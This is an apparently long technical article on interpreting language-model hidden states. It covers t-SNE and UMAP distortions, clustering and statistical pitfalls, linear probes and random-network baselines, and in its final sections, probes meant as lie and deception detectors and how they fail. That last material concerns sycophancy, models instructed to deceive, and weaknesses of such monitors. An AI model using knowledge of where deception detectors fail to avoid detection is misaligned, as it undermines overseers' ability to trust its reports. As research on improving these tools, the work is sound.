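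GPT-2 also adds a fixed bias vector to the output of each attention layer and each MLP, which could separate the groups on its own. LLaMA has no such biases, so they can't be the full explanation. They also don't explain why attention outputs from different layers end up together. The study does not include the same plot for an untrained network, which would help show how much of this comes from the architecture.

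The plot also doesn't show what effect the difference has. Later layers receive only the running sum, not the two outputs separately. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured an effect on that sum by tracking effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which hidden states spread, in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At the bottleneck the paper studies, attention raised effective rank by about 5% on average and the MLP lowered it by about 7%. The confidence intervals were wide (1% to 11% and 2% to 13%), but the signs were the same for both models on all three datasets.

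### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, first converts distances into probabilities. For each point $i$, it computes how likely every other point $j$ is to be its neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\!\left(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ varies by point. The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the program adjusts $\sigma_i$ until the entropy of point $i$'s probabilities equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. Points in crowded regions therefore get smaller widths than isolated points. The program then combines the two conditional probabilities for each pair into a single affinity, $P_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$.

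Next it gives every point a position $y_i$ in the plane and computes affinities for the plot:

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

It moves the points around to reduce the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of affinities, $\sum_{i \ne j} P_{ij}\log(P_{ij}/Q_{ij})$.

This objective makes several features of the plot unreliable. Placing two close neighbours far apart adds a lot to the sum because their $P_{ij}$ is large. A pair with $P_{ij}$ near zero adds almost nothing wherever its points land, and affects the result only through the general repulsion in the denominator of $Q$. So the distance between two clusters in the plot is only loosely related to the distance between the groups in the data. Because $\sigma_i$ adapts to local density, a tight cluster and a loose one can also come out the same size.

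The gaps also depend on the settings. In its early steps, t-SNE multiplies every $P_{ij}$ by a constant to pull neighbours together, a technique called early exaggeration. According to *Cluster and then Embed* (2025), a small constant separates the clusters more sharply, and a larger one emphasises the connections between them.

### How UMAP differs

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) also works in two stages, which van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, call the relationship phase and the mapping phase. It first builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours. The setting n_neighbors determines how many, and the link from $i$ to $j$ has the weight

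$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour always gets the full weight of 1, even when it is very far away. In the mapping phase, linked points attract each other and unlinked ones repel each other.

A small n_neighbors tends to break the data into many pieces, while a large one shows broader structure but loses detail. A second setting, min_dist, controls how tightly points can pack together in the plot. It doesn't affect the graph, so it can make clusters look denser without changing the relationships UMAP found.

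Wang and colleagues plotted their susceptibilities with UMAP, but they warn that it does not preserve global structure and makes data look roughly uniformly dense even when they are not. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) adds that careless use can produce false structure and too many clusters.

### Impostor datasets

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved how little a t-SNE plot says about the strength of clustering. They measured strength mainly with the silhouette score. For point $i$, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. Then

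$$s_i = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score for the dataset is the average over all points. It is near 1 for tight, distant clusters, near 0 for clusters that are barely separate, and negative when points are closer to another cluster than to their own.

The proof relies on the fact that adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance between different points does not change a t-SNE plot. The addition multiplies each exponential in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so the affinities stay the same.

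Take two clusters in which squared distances are 1 within a cluster and 4 between clusters:

| Added to each squared distance | Distance within | Distance between | Silhouette | t-SNE plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | Two clusters |
| 10 | 3.32 | 3.74 | 0.11 | The same |
| 100 | 10.05 | 10.20 | 0.015 | The same |

In the last row, points in different clusters are only about 1.5% further apart than points in the same cluster, but the plot doesn't show this. According to the theorem, any clustered dataset has an "impostor" with the same t-SNE plots at every perplexity, but with a silhouette score that is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's. Even a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data whose score is close to zero.

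To build an impostor dataset, Bergam and colleagues compute the squared distances between all pairs of points, shrink them, add 1 to each, and use classical multidimensional scaling to find points with the new distances. When they did this with measurements of 2,638 cells, the impostor's plot was hard to tell from the plot of the original data.

An exact impostor can need as many as $n-1$ dimensions, which is 999 for a thousand reviews, and each review has only 768 numbers. Ordinary noise can still produce an approximate impostor. If the experimenter adds enough independent noise to all 768 coordinates to raise the average squared distance by 10, the increase varies from pair to pair by well under 1. This variation is much smaller than the difference of 3 between the clusters, so the t-SNE plot would stay much the same while the silhouette fell from 0.50 to about 0.11.

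This is also useful, because t-SNE can find weak groups beneath a lot of high-dimensional noise, a benefit Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. But a wide gap in the plot doesn't show that the groups are far apart in the model.

### One extra point, and outliers that disappear

Adding a single point can also make real clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. After they added one point at the mean of the data, the t-SNE plot no longer showed the clusters, while the PCA plot hardly changed.

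This happens because the mean can be closer to every point than the points are to each other. In the second row of the table, the squared distances are 11 and 14. The squared distance from any point to the overall mean is about half their average, or 6.25, so the added point becomes every point's nearest neighbour. It takes a large share of the affinity that held each cluster together. At a perplexity of 1 it takes all of it, and Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE then can't distinguish a certain dataset with a silhouette of 0.42 from one with no clusters.

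They found a similar effect in vectors from the language model RoBERTa for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 artificial points, each a blend of a cluster average and some random articles, could halve the plot's silhouette score. Because these points were designed to disrupt the plot, the experiment shows what can happen, not what usually happens. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but several could change its clusters considerably.

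Conversely, t-SNE pulls distant outliers towards the rest of the data, because its probabilities give every point neighbours, however far away they are. Bergam and colleagues proved that, in a large dataset, t-SNE can't separate one point from the others by more than about 3.3 times their diameter (or 3.3 plot units, if they span less than one unit). In practice the multiple was rarely above 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the others, while PCA kept most of the frauds apart.

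UMAP also hid outliers in these tests, often by placing them deep inside clusters, but in the LLaMA plots it placed a few points far from all the others. Whether a point appears isolated or inside a cluster in a UMAP plot does not reliably indicate where it lies in the original space.

### When t-SNE recovers real clusters

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues in 2018, and George Linderman and Stefan Steinerberger in 2019, proved that t-SNE with suitable settings shows the clusters in data that are well enough clustered. These results are consistent with the impostor theorem because they predict the plot from data already known to be clustered, while someone reading a plot has to infer whether the data are clustered.

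The conditions are also demanding. Arora and colleagues require roughly spherical clusters with large distances between them, and Linderman and Steinerberger require a minimum affinity between every pair of points in a cluster. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) tested these conditions in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*. In COIL20 and DIGITS, two standard image collections, 23% and 48% of the pairs within clusters fell short of the minimum affinity. The separation condition failed in all seven datasets tested, whatever value they gave to its adjustable constant.

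A dataset that fails the conditions may still give a good plot, since the theorems show only that meeting them is sufficient. But Yang and colleagues found five real datasets in which t-SNE missed clusters that were plain in the table of similarities. On the three smallest, they tried perplexities from 10 to 150 and better optimisation algorithms. Those algorithms mostly reached a lower KL divergence without revealing the clusters, while another method produced clearer plots with a higher KL divergence. So a t-SNE plot without islands doesn't rule out clusters either.

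### Two methods that agree

A common defence of these plots is that t-SNE and UMAP show the same thing. Wen, Zhu and colleagues make this argument about arithmetic in Qwen3-4B in *The Shape of Addition* (2026). They gave the model 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and recorded its final-layer hidden state for the fifth digit of the answer. The UMAP plot had ten regions, one for each digit the model might write. Each region contained three strands, corresponding to a carry of 0, 1 or 2 from the columns to the right.

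The ten regions are expected, because the model turns this hidden state directly into scores for the next token. The strands are more interesting. t-SNE showed them, but PCA did not, because its first two components explained only 18% of the variance. Wen and colleagues call the t-SNE result strong evidence that the structure is intrinsic to the residual stream.

The agreement between the two methods rules out a quirk of one program. But both methods start from each point's nearest neighbours and rescale distances locally, so they share many faults. When Bergam and colleagues gave UMAP the real cell data and the impostor, it too drew much the same clusters for both, although it moved them around. The agreement does support the claim that hidden states with the same carry tend to be near each other, but it can't show how far apart the strands are. The strands also look equally prominent partly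 because Wen and colleagues made the three carries equally common at this position. With random digits, a carry of 1 would occur about two thirds of the time.

They also compared the plots by trustworthiness, a score that penalises false neighbours:

$$T(k) = 1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in U_k(i)}\bigl(r(i,j)-k\bigr)$$

Here $U_k(i)$ is the set of points that are among $i$'s $k$ nearest neighbours in the plot but not in the original space, and $r(i,j)$ is the original rank of $j$ among the neighbours of $i$. A perfect plot scores 1 and a random arrangement about 0.5. With $k=50$, UMAP scored 0.995, t-SNE 0.991 and PCA 0.863. Scores this close to 1 can make a plot seem more accurate than it is. With 10,000 points, 0.995 means that a neighbour in the plot lies on average about 47 places outside the true top 50, counting correct neighbours as zero.

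The score uses only ranks, and adding a constant to all squared distances doesn't change them, so an impostor would get exactly the same trustworthiness as the real data. The score also doesn't directly penalise a plot for separating true neighbours, though a companion score, continuity, does. Choosing a method or its settings by trustworthiness therefore favours plots that preserve small neighbourhoods, even if they split a continuous cloud into separate clusters. Van der Hoorn and colleagues add that such scores are hard to interpret for a single plot, and that some depend on their own settings, such as $k$.

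Wen and colleagues have better evidence that doesn't rely on a plot. They treat the columns to the right as a decimal number whose whole part is the carry, so 1.96 means a carry of 1 that is nearly a 2. They measured the distance from a group's centre in all 2,560 dimensions, and it changed with this number as they expected, apart from some exceptions around the digits 8 and 9. The model's off-by-one errors also peaked when this value was close to a whole number.

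In a further test, shifting hidden states along the line between the centres of two groups switched the model's answer between 4 and 5. States near the boundary needed smaller shifts than typical states did. However, the two groups differed in output digit as well as carry, so the test does not isolate the carry.

### Clusters from any data

An experimenter can use an algorithm to find clusters instead of judging a plot by eye. The most common is k-means. The user picks a number $k$, and the program starts with $k$ centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

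The clustering algorithm returns $k$ groups from any data. If the points are spread evenly along a line and $k=2$, it cuts the line in the middle. The two halves have a silhouette of about 0.63, which is higher than the 0.50 of the two genuine clusters in the table. Hidden states with one dominant principal component closely resemble such a line.

Experimenters often try several values of $k$ and keep the one with the best silhouette. The silhouette is only defined for two or more clusters, so this method always selects at least two, even when the data has only one. The gap statistic can be used to detect a single cluster because it compares the spread within clusters with the spread in random data that has no clusters.

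Density methods do not need the number of clusters, $k$, in advance. DBSCAN joins points that have enough neighbours within a fixed radius and labels isolated points as noise. It struggles when some clusters are denser than others. HDBSCAN handles this by building a hierarchy of clusters, which takes more computation. Users still have to choose settings for both methods, and in high dimensions the distances between points become so similar that density is hard to estimate.

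People often run clustering algorithms on the two-dimensional plot because separate groups of points are easy to find there. The clusters then reflect the plot's distortions, and a silhouette score computed from the plotted positions measures how well t-SNE or UMAP separated the groups. *Cluster and then Embed* proposes clustering the data before plotting it.

Another error is to find groups and then test for a difference between them using the same data. Suppose the values of 1,000 reviews along some direction follow a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. k-means with $k=2$ splits them near the middle. The halves have means of about −0.8 and 0.8, and a standard t-test gives a t value of around 42. The p-value is practically zero even though there is only one group, because k-means had already separated the low values from the high ones.

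Splitting the data doesn't necessarily fix this. If the experimenter finds the centres on 500 reviews, assigns the other 500 to the nearest centre and tests the same direction, the difference will be just as large. The experimenter has to use the held-out reviews to test something that the clustering did not already determine, such as whether the clusters predict sentiment labels that were not used in the clustering.

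### Checks on the original vectors

The most direct check uses the full vectors. For GPT-2, an experimenter could find each attention output's 15 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity in all 768 dimensions and count how many are also attention outputs. Excluding neighbours from the same layer would show whether attention outputs resemble each other across layers. Van der Hoorn and colleagues propose a similar measure, the share of link weight in the neighbour graph that joins points with the same label. If the graph separates the labels but the plot does not, the mapping failed to preserve the separation.

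Resampling tests whether the clusters depend on particular data. The experimenter draws new sets of passages, repeats the clustering and checks which points stay together. Resampling whole passages is better than resampling tokens, because tokens from one passage are not independent. Stable clusters may still be artificial, because k-means will cut an elongated cloud in about the same place every time. Wang and colleagues tested a different kind of stability by repeating their UMAP plot for four models trained from different seeds. Similar kinds of token appeared in similar places, which suggests that the pattern does not depend on one training run.

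To test for more than one cluster, the experimenter can generate data from a single Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance as the hidden states, and process it with the same steps and settings. Repeating this a few hundred times shows what scores to expect from a single cluster of this kind. A higher score for the real data rules out a single Gaussian cloud, but not a single cloud that is curved or has long tails.

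Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used held-out data and compared their results with chance. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in Reddit comments and recorded the hidden states. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier on 80% of the examples and used its accuracy on the other 20% as the distance between the two. They used these distances to map the emotions at every layer, then compared the maps with human ratings of how pleasant and intense each emotion is.

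They shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times to see how good a match chance would produce. The real maps matched the human ratings significantly better than the shuffled ones in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. The maps included only examples the model had classified correctly, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral, which probably made the emotions look more distinct than they are in general. The test also measures how the emotions are arranged, not whether there are gaps between them, so a smooth spread with no clusters could pass.

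## Probes on BERT and Pythia compared with untrained networks

The classifiers that Choi and Weber trained on pairs of emotions are probes. A probe's score is easy to misread because probes can predict sentiment, parts of speech and the locations of cities even from networks whose parameters are partly or wholly random. Comparing the trained model with such networks shows how much of a probe's score depends on what the model learned in training.

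### Training and scoring a linear probe

For the 1,000 film reviews, a logistic-regression probe turns each hidden state $h$ into a probability that the review is favourable:

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Let $y_i$ be 1 for a favourable review and 0 for a hostile one. Training adjusts the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \bigl[y_i\log p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(h_i))\bigr] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

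The sum is small when the probe gives high probabilities to the correct labels. The last term penalises large weights, which reduces overfitting to chance patterns in the training reviews. The language model's own parameters stay fixed.

If the property is a number, such as latitude, experimenters usually use ridge regression. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 and Pythia models and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each name. With the hidden states in a matrix $A$ and the true latitudes and longitudes in $Y$, the probe's weights are

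$$\hat W = (A^{\top}A+\lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}Y$$

and its predictions are $A\hat W$. The usual score, $R^2$, compares the squared errors with those from always guessing the mean:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0. On places held out of training, the linear probe scored 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 0.91 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the score for the 7-billion-parameter model only to 0.90, so a linear probe can recover nearly as much as the more flexible one.

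For two-way labels, researchers report accuracy or the AUROC (also written AUC). If the labels are favourable and hostile reviews, the AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random favourable review higher than a random hostile one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

### 200 prompts in 2,048 dimensions

A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 counts the labellings that a linear classifier can fit perfectly. For $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and a boundary through the origin, the number is

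$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

provided that the points are in general position, which roughly means that they don't line up by coincidence. When $N$ is no larger than $d$, the sum includes every term and equals $2^{N-1}$, so $C(N,d) = 2^N$. That is every possible labelling, which is why some direction will separate 200 prompts with 2,048 numbers each even if a coin toss decides the labels.

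An accuracy of 100% on the training prompts is therefore not evidence that the network encodes the label. Adding prompts helps slowly, because a linear classifier can still fit half of all labellings when $N = 2d$, or 4,096 prompts here. The offset $b$ adds one more dimension.

The probe cannot fit the labels of held-out prompts in this way, because $w$ and $b$ are already fixed. If those labels came from coin tosses, it would get about half of them right. The held-out set must also be large enough to make a high accuracy by chance unlikely. With 40 held-out prompts, about one probe in 13 would get at least 25 coin-toss labels right, an accuracy of 62.5%. Many studies use 10-fold cross-validation to make better use of the data. They divide the prompts into ten parts, train on nine, test on the remaining one, and repeat until every part has been tested on.

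### Splits by template and topic

A random split can still let the probe succeed by matching test examples to near-copies in the training set. Suppose an experimenter writes ten templates, fills each with 20 different names, and gives all the prompts from one template the same label. A random split puts prompts from every template in both sets, so the probe only has to identify the template to get the label right. Keeping all prompts from a template in the same set prevents this. Likewise, all reviews of the same film should be in one set.

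The difference can be large for place data. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) trained probes on the same places with Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B. With random splits, $R^2$ for latitude was 0.75 for Pythia and 0.89 for Llama-2. When he held out each of five continents in turn, it fell to −0.31 and −0.22, which is worse than guessing the mean. With the Americas held out, half of the longitudes predicted from Llama-2 were wrong by more than 150 degrees.

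Holding out a continent is a hard test because the probe has to extrapolate to longitudes absent from its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark instead held out one country at a time. For each place, they measured the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. For the largest Llama-2, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing from the probe's training data, compared with 0.5 for random predictions. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to other countries, but in the wrong position.

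They considered this weak evidence that the model represents space. They suggest that the model could instead have a separate yes-or-no feature for each country, with the probe learning each country's coordinates from its training labels. Knowing the country would be enough for an excellent score. According to Barenholtz, placing every item at its country's average position gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude.

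Choosing the layer also requires separate data, because an experimenter who tries 32 layers on the test set and reports the best has partly fitted the probe to that set. Barenholtz set aside a fifth of the training places to choose the layer and used the test places only once.

### Random tags for words

A probe may also succeed by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and remember its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

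A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real task is poor evidence that it extracts grammar better, since it can also memorise arbitrary labels. A probe with ten hidden units still scored 97.2% on the real task but only 80.6% on the control task.

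Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer was more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

Other researchers have criticised the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the task for every word in the training set. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a randomised model. The control score therefore depends on both the hidden states and the probe's capacity to memorise, which makes a difference in selectivity between two models hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues still include selectivity among the baselines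 for probes. Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same hidden states.

### The salmon and the random network

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis divided the scan into many small volumes, called voxels, and tested each one separately. Some of the salmon's voxels appeared to predict the emotional situations. The researchers had not corrected for the number of tests, and with enough tests some will give a positive result by chance.

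An experimenter with a language model can easily make the same mistake. Suppose they take 20 principal components from each of 12 layers and test all 240 for correlation with sentiment. Even if no component is related to sentiment, about 12 will pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, and a report that describes only the best one will look convincing.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and here gives about 0.0002. This is stricter than necessary when tests overlap, as they do for neighbouring layers. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The experimenter can also use half of the reviews to choose one component, then test only that component on the other half.

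In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) gave random values to all the parameters of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the randomized network and averaged each sentence's token vectors. Several principal components of these averages correlated with sentiment, and a probe classified the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

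Correcting for the number of tests would not necessarily remove this result, because a random network, unlike the salmon's brain, can carry real information about its input. Its embedding table is random but still gives each word its own vector. The average of these vectors over a sentence is a blurred record of its words, which the random layers do not completely erase. A linear probe can learn to raise its score for the vector for "wonderful" and lower it for the vector for "awful". It would be a mistake to attribute this information to BERT's training, since the untrained network has it too.

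### A p-value from random networks

To test whether training matters, Méloux and colleagues train the same kind of probe on $B$ randomised versions of the network. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1+\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{I}\{T^{(b)}_{\mathrm{null}}\ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the probe's score on the trained network and $T^{(b)}_{\mathrm{null}}$ is its score on random network $b$. The sum counts the random networks that did at least as well as the trained one. The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ networks, so the chance of a false positive stays within the threshold for any $B$.

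With $B$ random networks, the smallest possible p-value is $\hat p = 1/(B+1)$, which occurs when the trained network beats all of them. This minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 networks and 1/101, or about 0.0099, with 100.

To pass the Bonferroni threshold for 240 tests, the experimenter would need at least 4,799 random networks. The experimenter could instead record only the strongest of the 240 correlations in each random network and compare the trained network's strongest correlation with those. This is a single test, so 20 random networks are enough.

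### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

Méloux and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 100 randomised networks and 10-fold cross-validation:

| Property | Model | Data | Randomised parameters | Trained layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT-base | 1,000 IMDb sentences | All | None |
| Part of speech | BERT-base | 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003 | All | Middle layers only |
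| Latitude and longitude | Pythia-160m | Place names from Gurnee and Tegmark | Transformer blocks, but not embeddings | Final layers, clearly |

For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but none differed significantly from the random networks. At a threshold of 0.05, this means at least five of the 100 random networks matched or beat the trained one at each layer. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

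The test may also have been too weak to detect a real difference. Each probe was trained on 900 sentences, each represented by 768 numbers, and by Cover's theorem a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of 900 points in 768 dimensions. Unless the penalty on large weights was strong, the probes could have overfitted on both the trained and untrained networks, which would make the two harder to tell apart. A larger set of sentences could change the result.

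For parts of speech, accuracy was highest in the middle layers. Only those layers beat the untrained networks, and the margin was much smaller than their margin over always guessing the most common tag. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves and remains after passing through untrained layers.

In the test on places, the researchers kept Pythia's trained embeddings and randomised only the blocks after them. A probe on the embeddings alone reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the last random layer. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than probes on the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

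The 25 standard deviations are measured against how much the random networks differ from each other, which may be very little. If their $R^2$ values had a standard deviation of 0.003, the gain would be 0.075. So the effect of training is almost certainly real, but modest in this small model. The embeddings alone already beat random guessing by about 100 standard deviations. An experimenter who used only random guessing as a baseline would credit the whole network with geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

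Méloux and colleagues do not mention correcting for the number of layers. With 12 layers, the Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.004, and a comparison with only 100 random networks cannot produce a p-value that low. This hardly matters for Pythia's final layers, but the result is less certain for any BERT layer that only just passed the part-of-speech test.

### How much of the map comes from words

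The layers of Pythia-2.8B add a good deal more than the small gain seen in Pythia-160m. In the larger model, Barenholtz found that $R^2$ for latitude rose from 0.50 at the input to 0.76 at the layer he selected, and $R^2$ for longitude rose from 0.57 to 0.79.

They might still be adding associations between words rather than a map. To find out how much a probe could recover from such associations alone, Barenholtz replaced the hidden states with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on which other words tend to appear near it. Places in one country share a language, institutions and neighbours, and a probe can use the word associations this creates. A probe on the average of the vectors for the words in each place name reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59.

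Place names are often ambiguous, so he also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. These reached 0.79 on both coordinates, about the same as Pythia-2.8B on the same places. Llama-2-7B reached 0.89 and 0.90. The comparison favours the article vectors because each is already matched to the right place, while a language model has to infer the place from its name.

The language models' typical predictions were more precise than the article vectors', even where their $R^2$ was no higher. The median error was 2,448 km for the article vectors, 1,192 km for Pythia-2.8B and 758 km for Llama-2-7B. But within countries, even Llama-2-7B ordered places worse than a model with an accurate map should, with correlations of 0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude.

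### What each baseline rules out

Random networks are only one kind of baseline. Méloux and colleagues list several others, and they answer different questions:

| Baseline | What beating it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters random | The architecture and the input alone explain the score | Whether the trained embeddings are enough |
| Trained embeddings, random blocks | The token embeddings explain the score | Whether the later layers add more than word associations |
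| Shuffled labels | The probe would score as well on meaningless labels | Whether an untrained network would do as well |
| Random rotation of the hidden states | The result would be the same for any choice of axes | Whether training produced the structure |
| Early checkpoint | The structure was already there early in training | Which later change produced it |

The rotation baseline does not work for an ordinary linear probe. If a rotation $R$ turns every hidden state $h$ into $Rh$, a probe with weights $Rw$ gives the same products as the original probe with weights $w$, since $(Rw)\cdot(Rh) = w\cdot h$. $Rw$ also has the same length as $w$, so the penalty on large weights does not change. The probe therefore gets the same score after the rotation, whether or not the model learned anything. Rotations are useful for testing claims about single neurons or coordinates, which depend on the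 axes.

Shuffling the labels takes little compute but gives a weak test. A probe on the randomly initialized BERT would pass it on film reviews, because the network's hidden states contain information about the words. Early checkpoints are a practical baseline for Pythia because its developers published them.

A probe on a trained network may fail to beat the untrained baseline even when the trained network contains the information. Both networks may carry it from the input, in which case the comparison measures only what training added. The sample may be too small, or the trained network may store the property in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The probe scores may also match when the trained network uses the information and the untrained one only passes it along. Méloux and colleagues suggest testing properties that a probe cannot read linearly from the tokens, since success would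 then be harder to attribute to the input.

### Truth, lies and whatever goes with them

A probe that beats all of these baselines may still have learned a different property from the one in its labels. For example, to check that probes were detecting emotions rather than emotion words, researchers had a model write stories that conveyed an emotion without naming it. But a story about grief still contains other words that go with grief, and Barenholtz found that averaged static word vectors could tell the emotions apart in such stories with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88.

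The problem is more serious for truth, because people would like to use such probes as lie detectors. In a paper published in 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, a way to find a truth direction without any labels. The method writes each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". It subtracts the average hidden state of each version, so that the probe cannot simply detect the word "yes". It then trains a probe to minimise

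$$\bigl(p(x^+)+p(x^-)-1\bigr)^2+\min\bigl(p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\bigr)^2$$

where $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the two versions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is small when one of them is near zero, which prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Truth satisfies both conditions, but so do many other properties. Suppose a probe gives a high probability to "yes" if the question mentions an animal and to "no" if it does not. Its two probabilities add up to one and one of them is always near zero, so its loss is close to zero even though it ignores the truth. Later in 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved this in general and tested it. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, the method often found a direction that distinguished the two words instead of the correct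 answers. It tends to find whichever feature that meets both conditions is most prominent in the hidden states.

Probes trained with labels have a similar weakness, since another property may match the labels in the training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception, and finds that they differ mainly in their training data. One was trained on simple statements about cities and translations, in both affirmative and negated forms. Without the negations, a probe could learn that "Paris" and "France" belong together, and then classify the claim that Paris is not in France as true. Some probes presented as deception detectors were effectively trained to detect lies, which is not quite the same as detecting deception.

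Recent tests on new datasets give mixed results. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truthfulness probes trained on one task often fail on another, though they transfer between some pairs of tasks. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but probes trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those five.

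Probes trained on a form of lying that the paper calls expectation-inverted had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the other datasets. Given one lie and one truthful example, they scored the truthful one as more likely to be a lie about 72% of the time. A probe that had learned nothing relevant would have an AUROC of about 0.5, so these probes probably learned something that went with lying in their own training data and with truthfulness in the other datasets.

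A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so poor transfer between two datasets does not rule out a general truth direction. But the combined probe might still fail on a new kind of lie, because with thousands of dimensions available, one direction could combine several separate features, one for each dataset.

Testing probes on kinds of lie left out of their training data checks this more directly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does this with four open-weight models. It counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instructions, unless the honest replies followed similar ones. The study scores each probe on up to three other kinds of lie, but only Llama has data for all three, which limits comparisons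 between models.

### What to report, and what it costs

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to specify the behaviour they are explaining, the inputs it covers, the explanations they considered and how they measure error. They also want researchers to report how much error remains, how uncertain the result is and which baselines it beat. They ask researchers to state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and whether the evidence fits only one explanation or several (identifiability).

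For the film reviews, the experimenter might report that a linear probe at layer 6, chosen in advance, classified 180 of 200 held-out reviews correctly (90%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%). If none of 100 random networks did as well, the p-value would be 1/101. The experimenter would add that the result covers only English film reviews in one model and does not show that the model uses the information.

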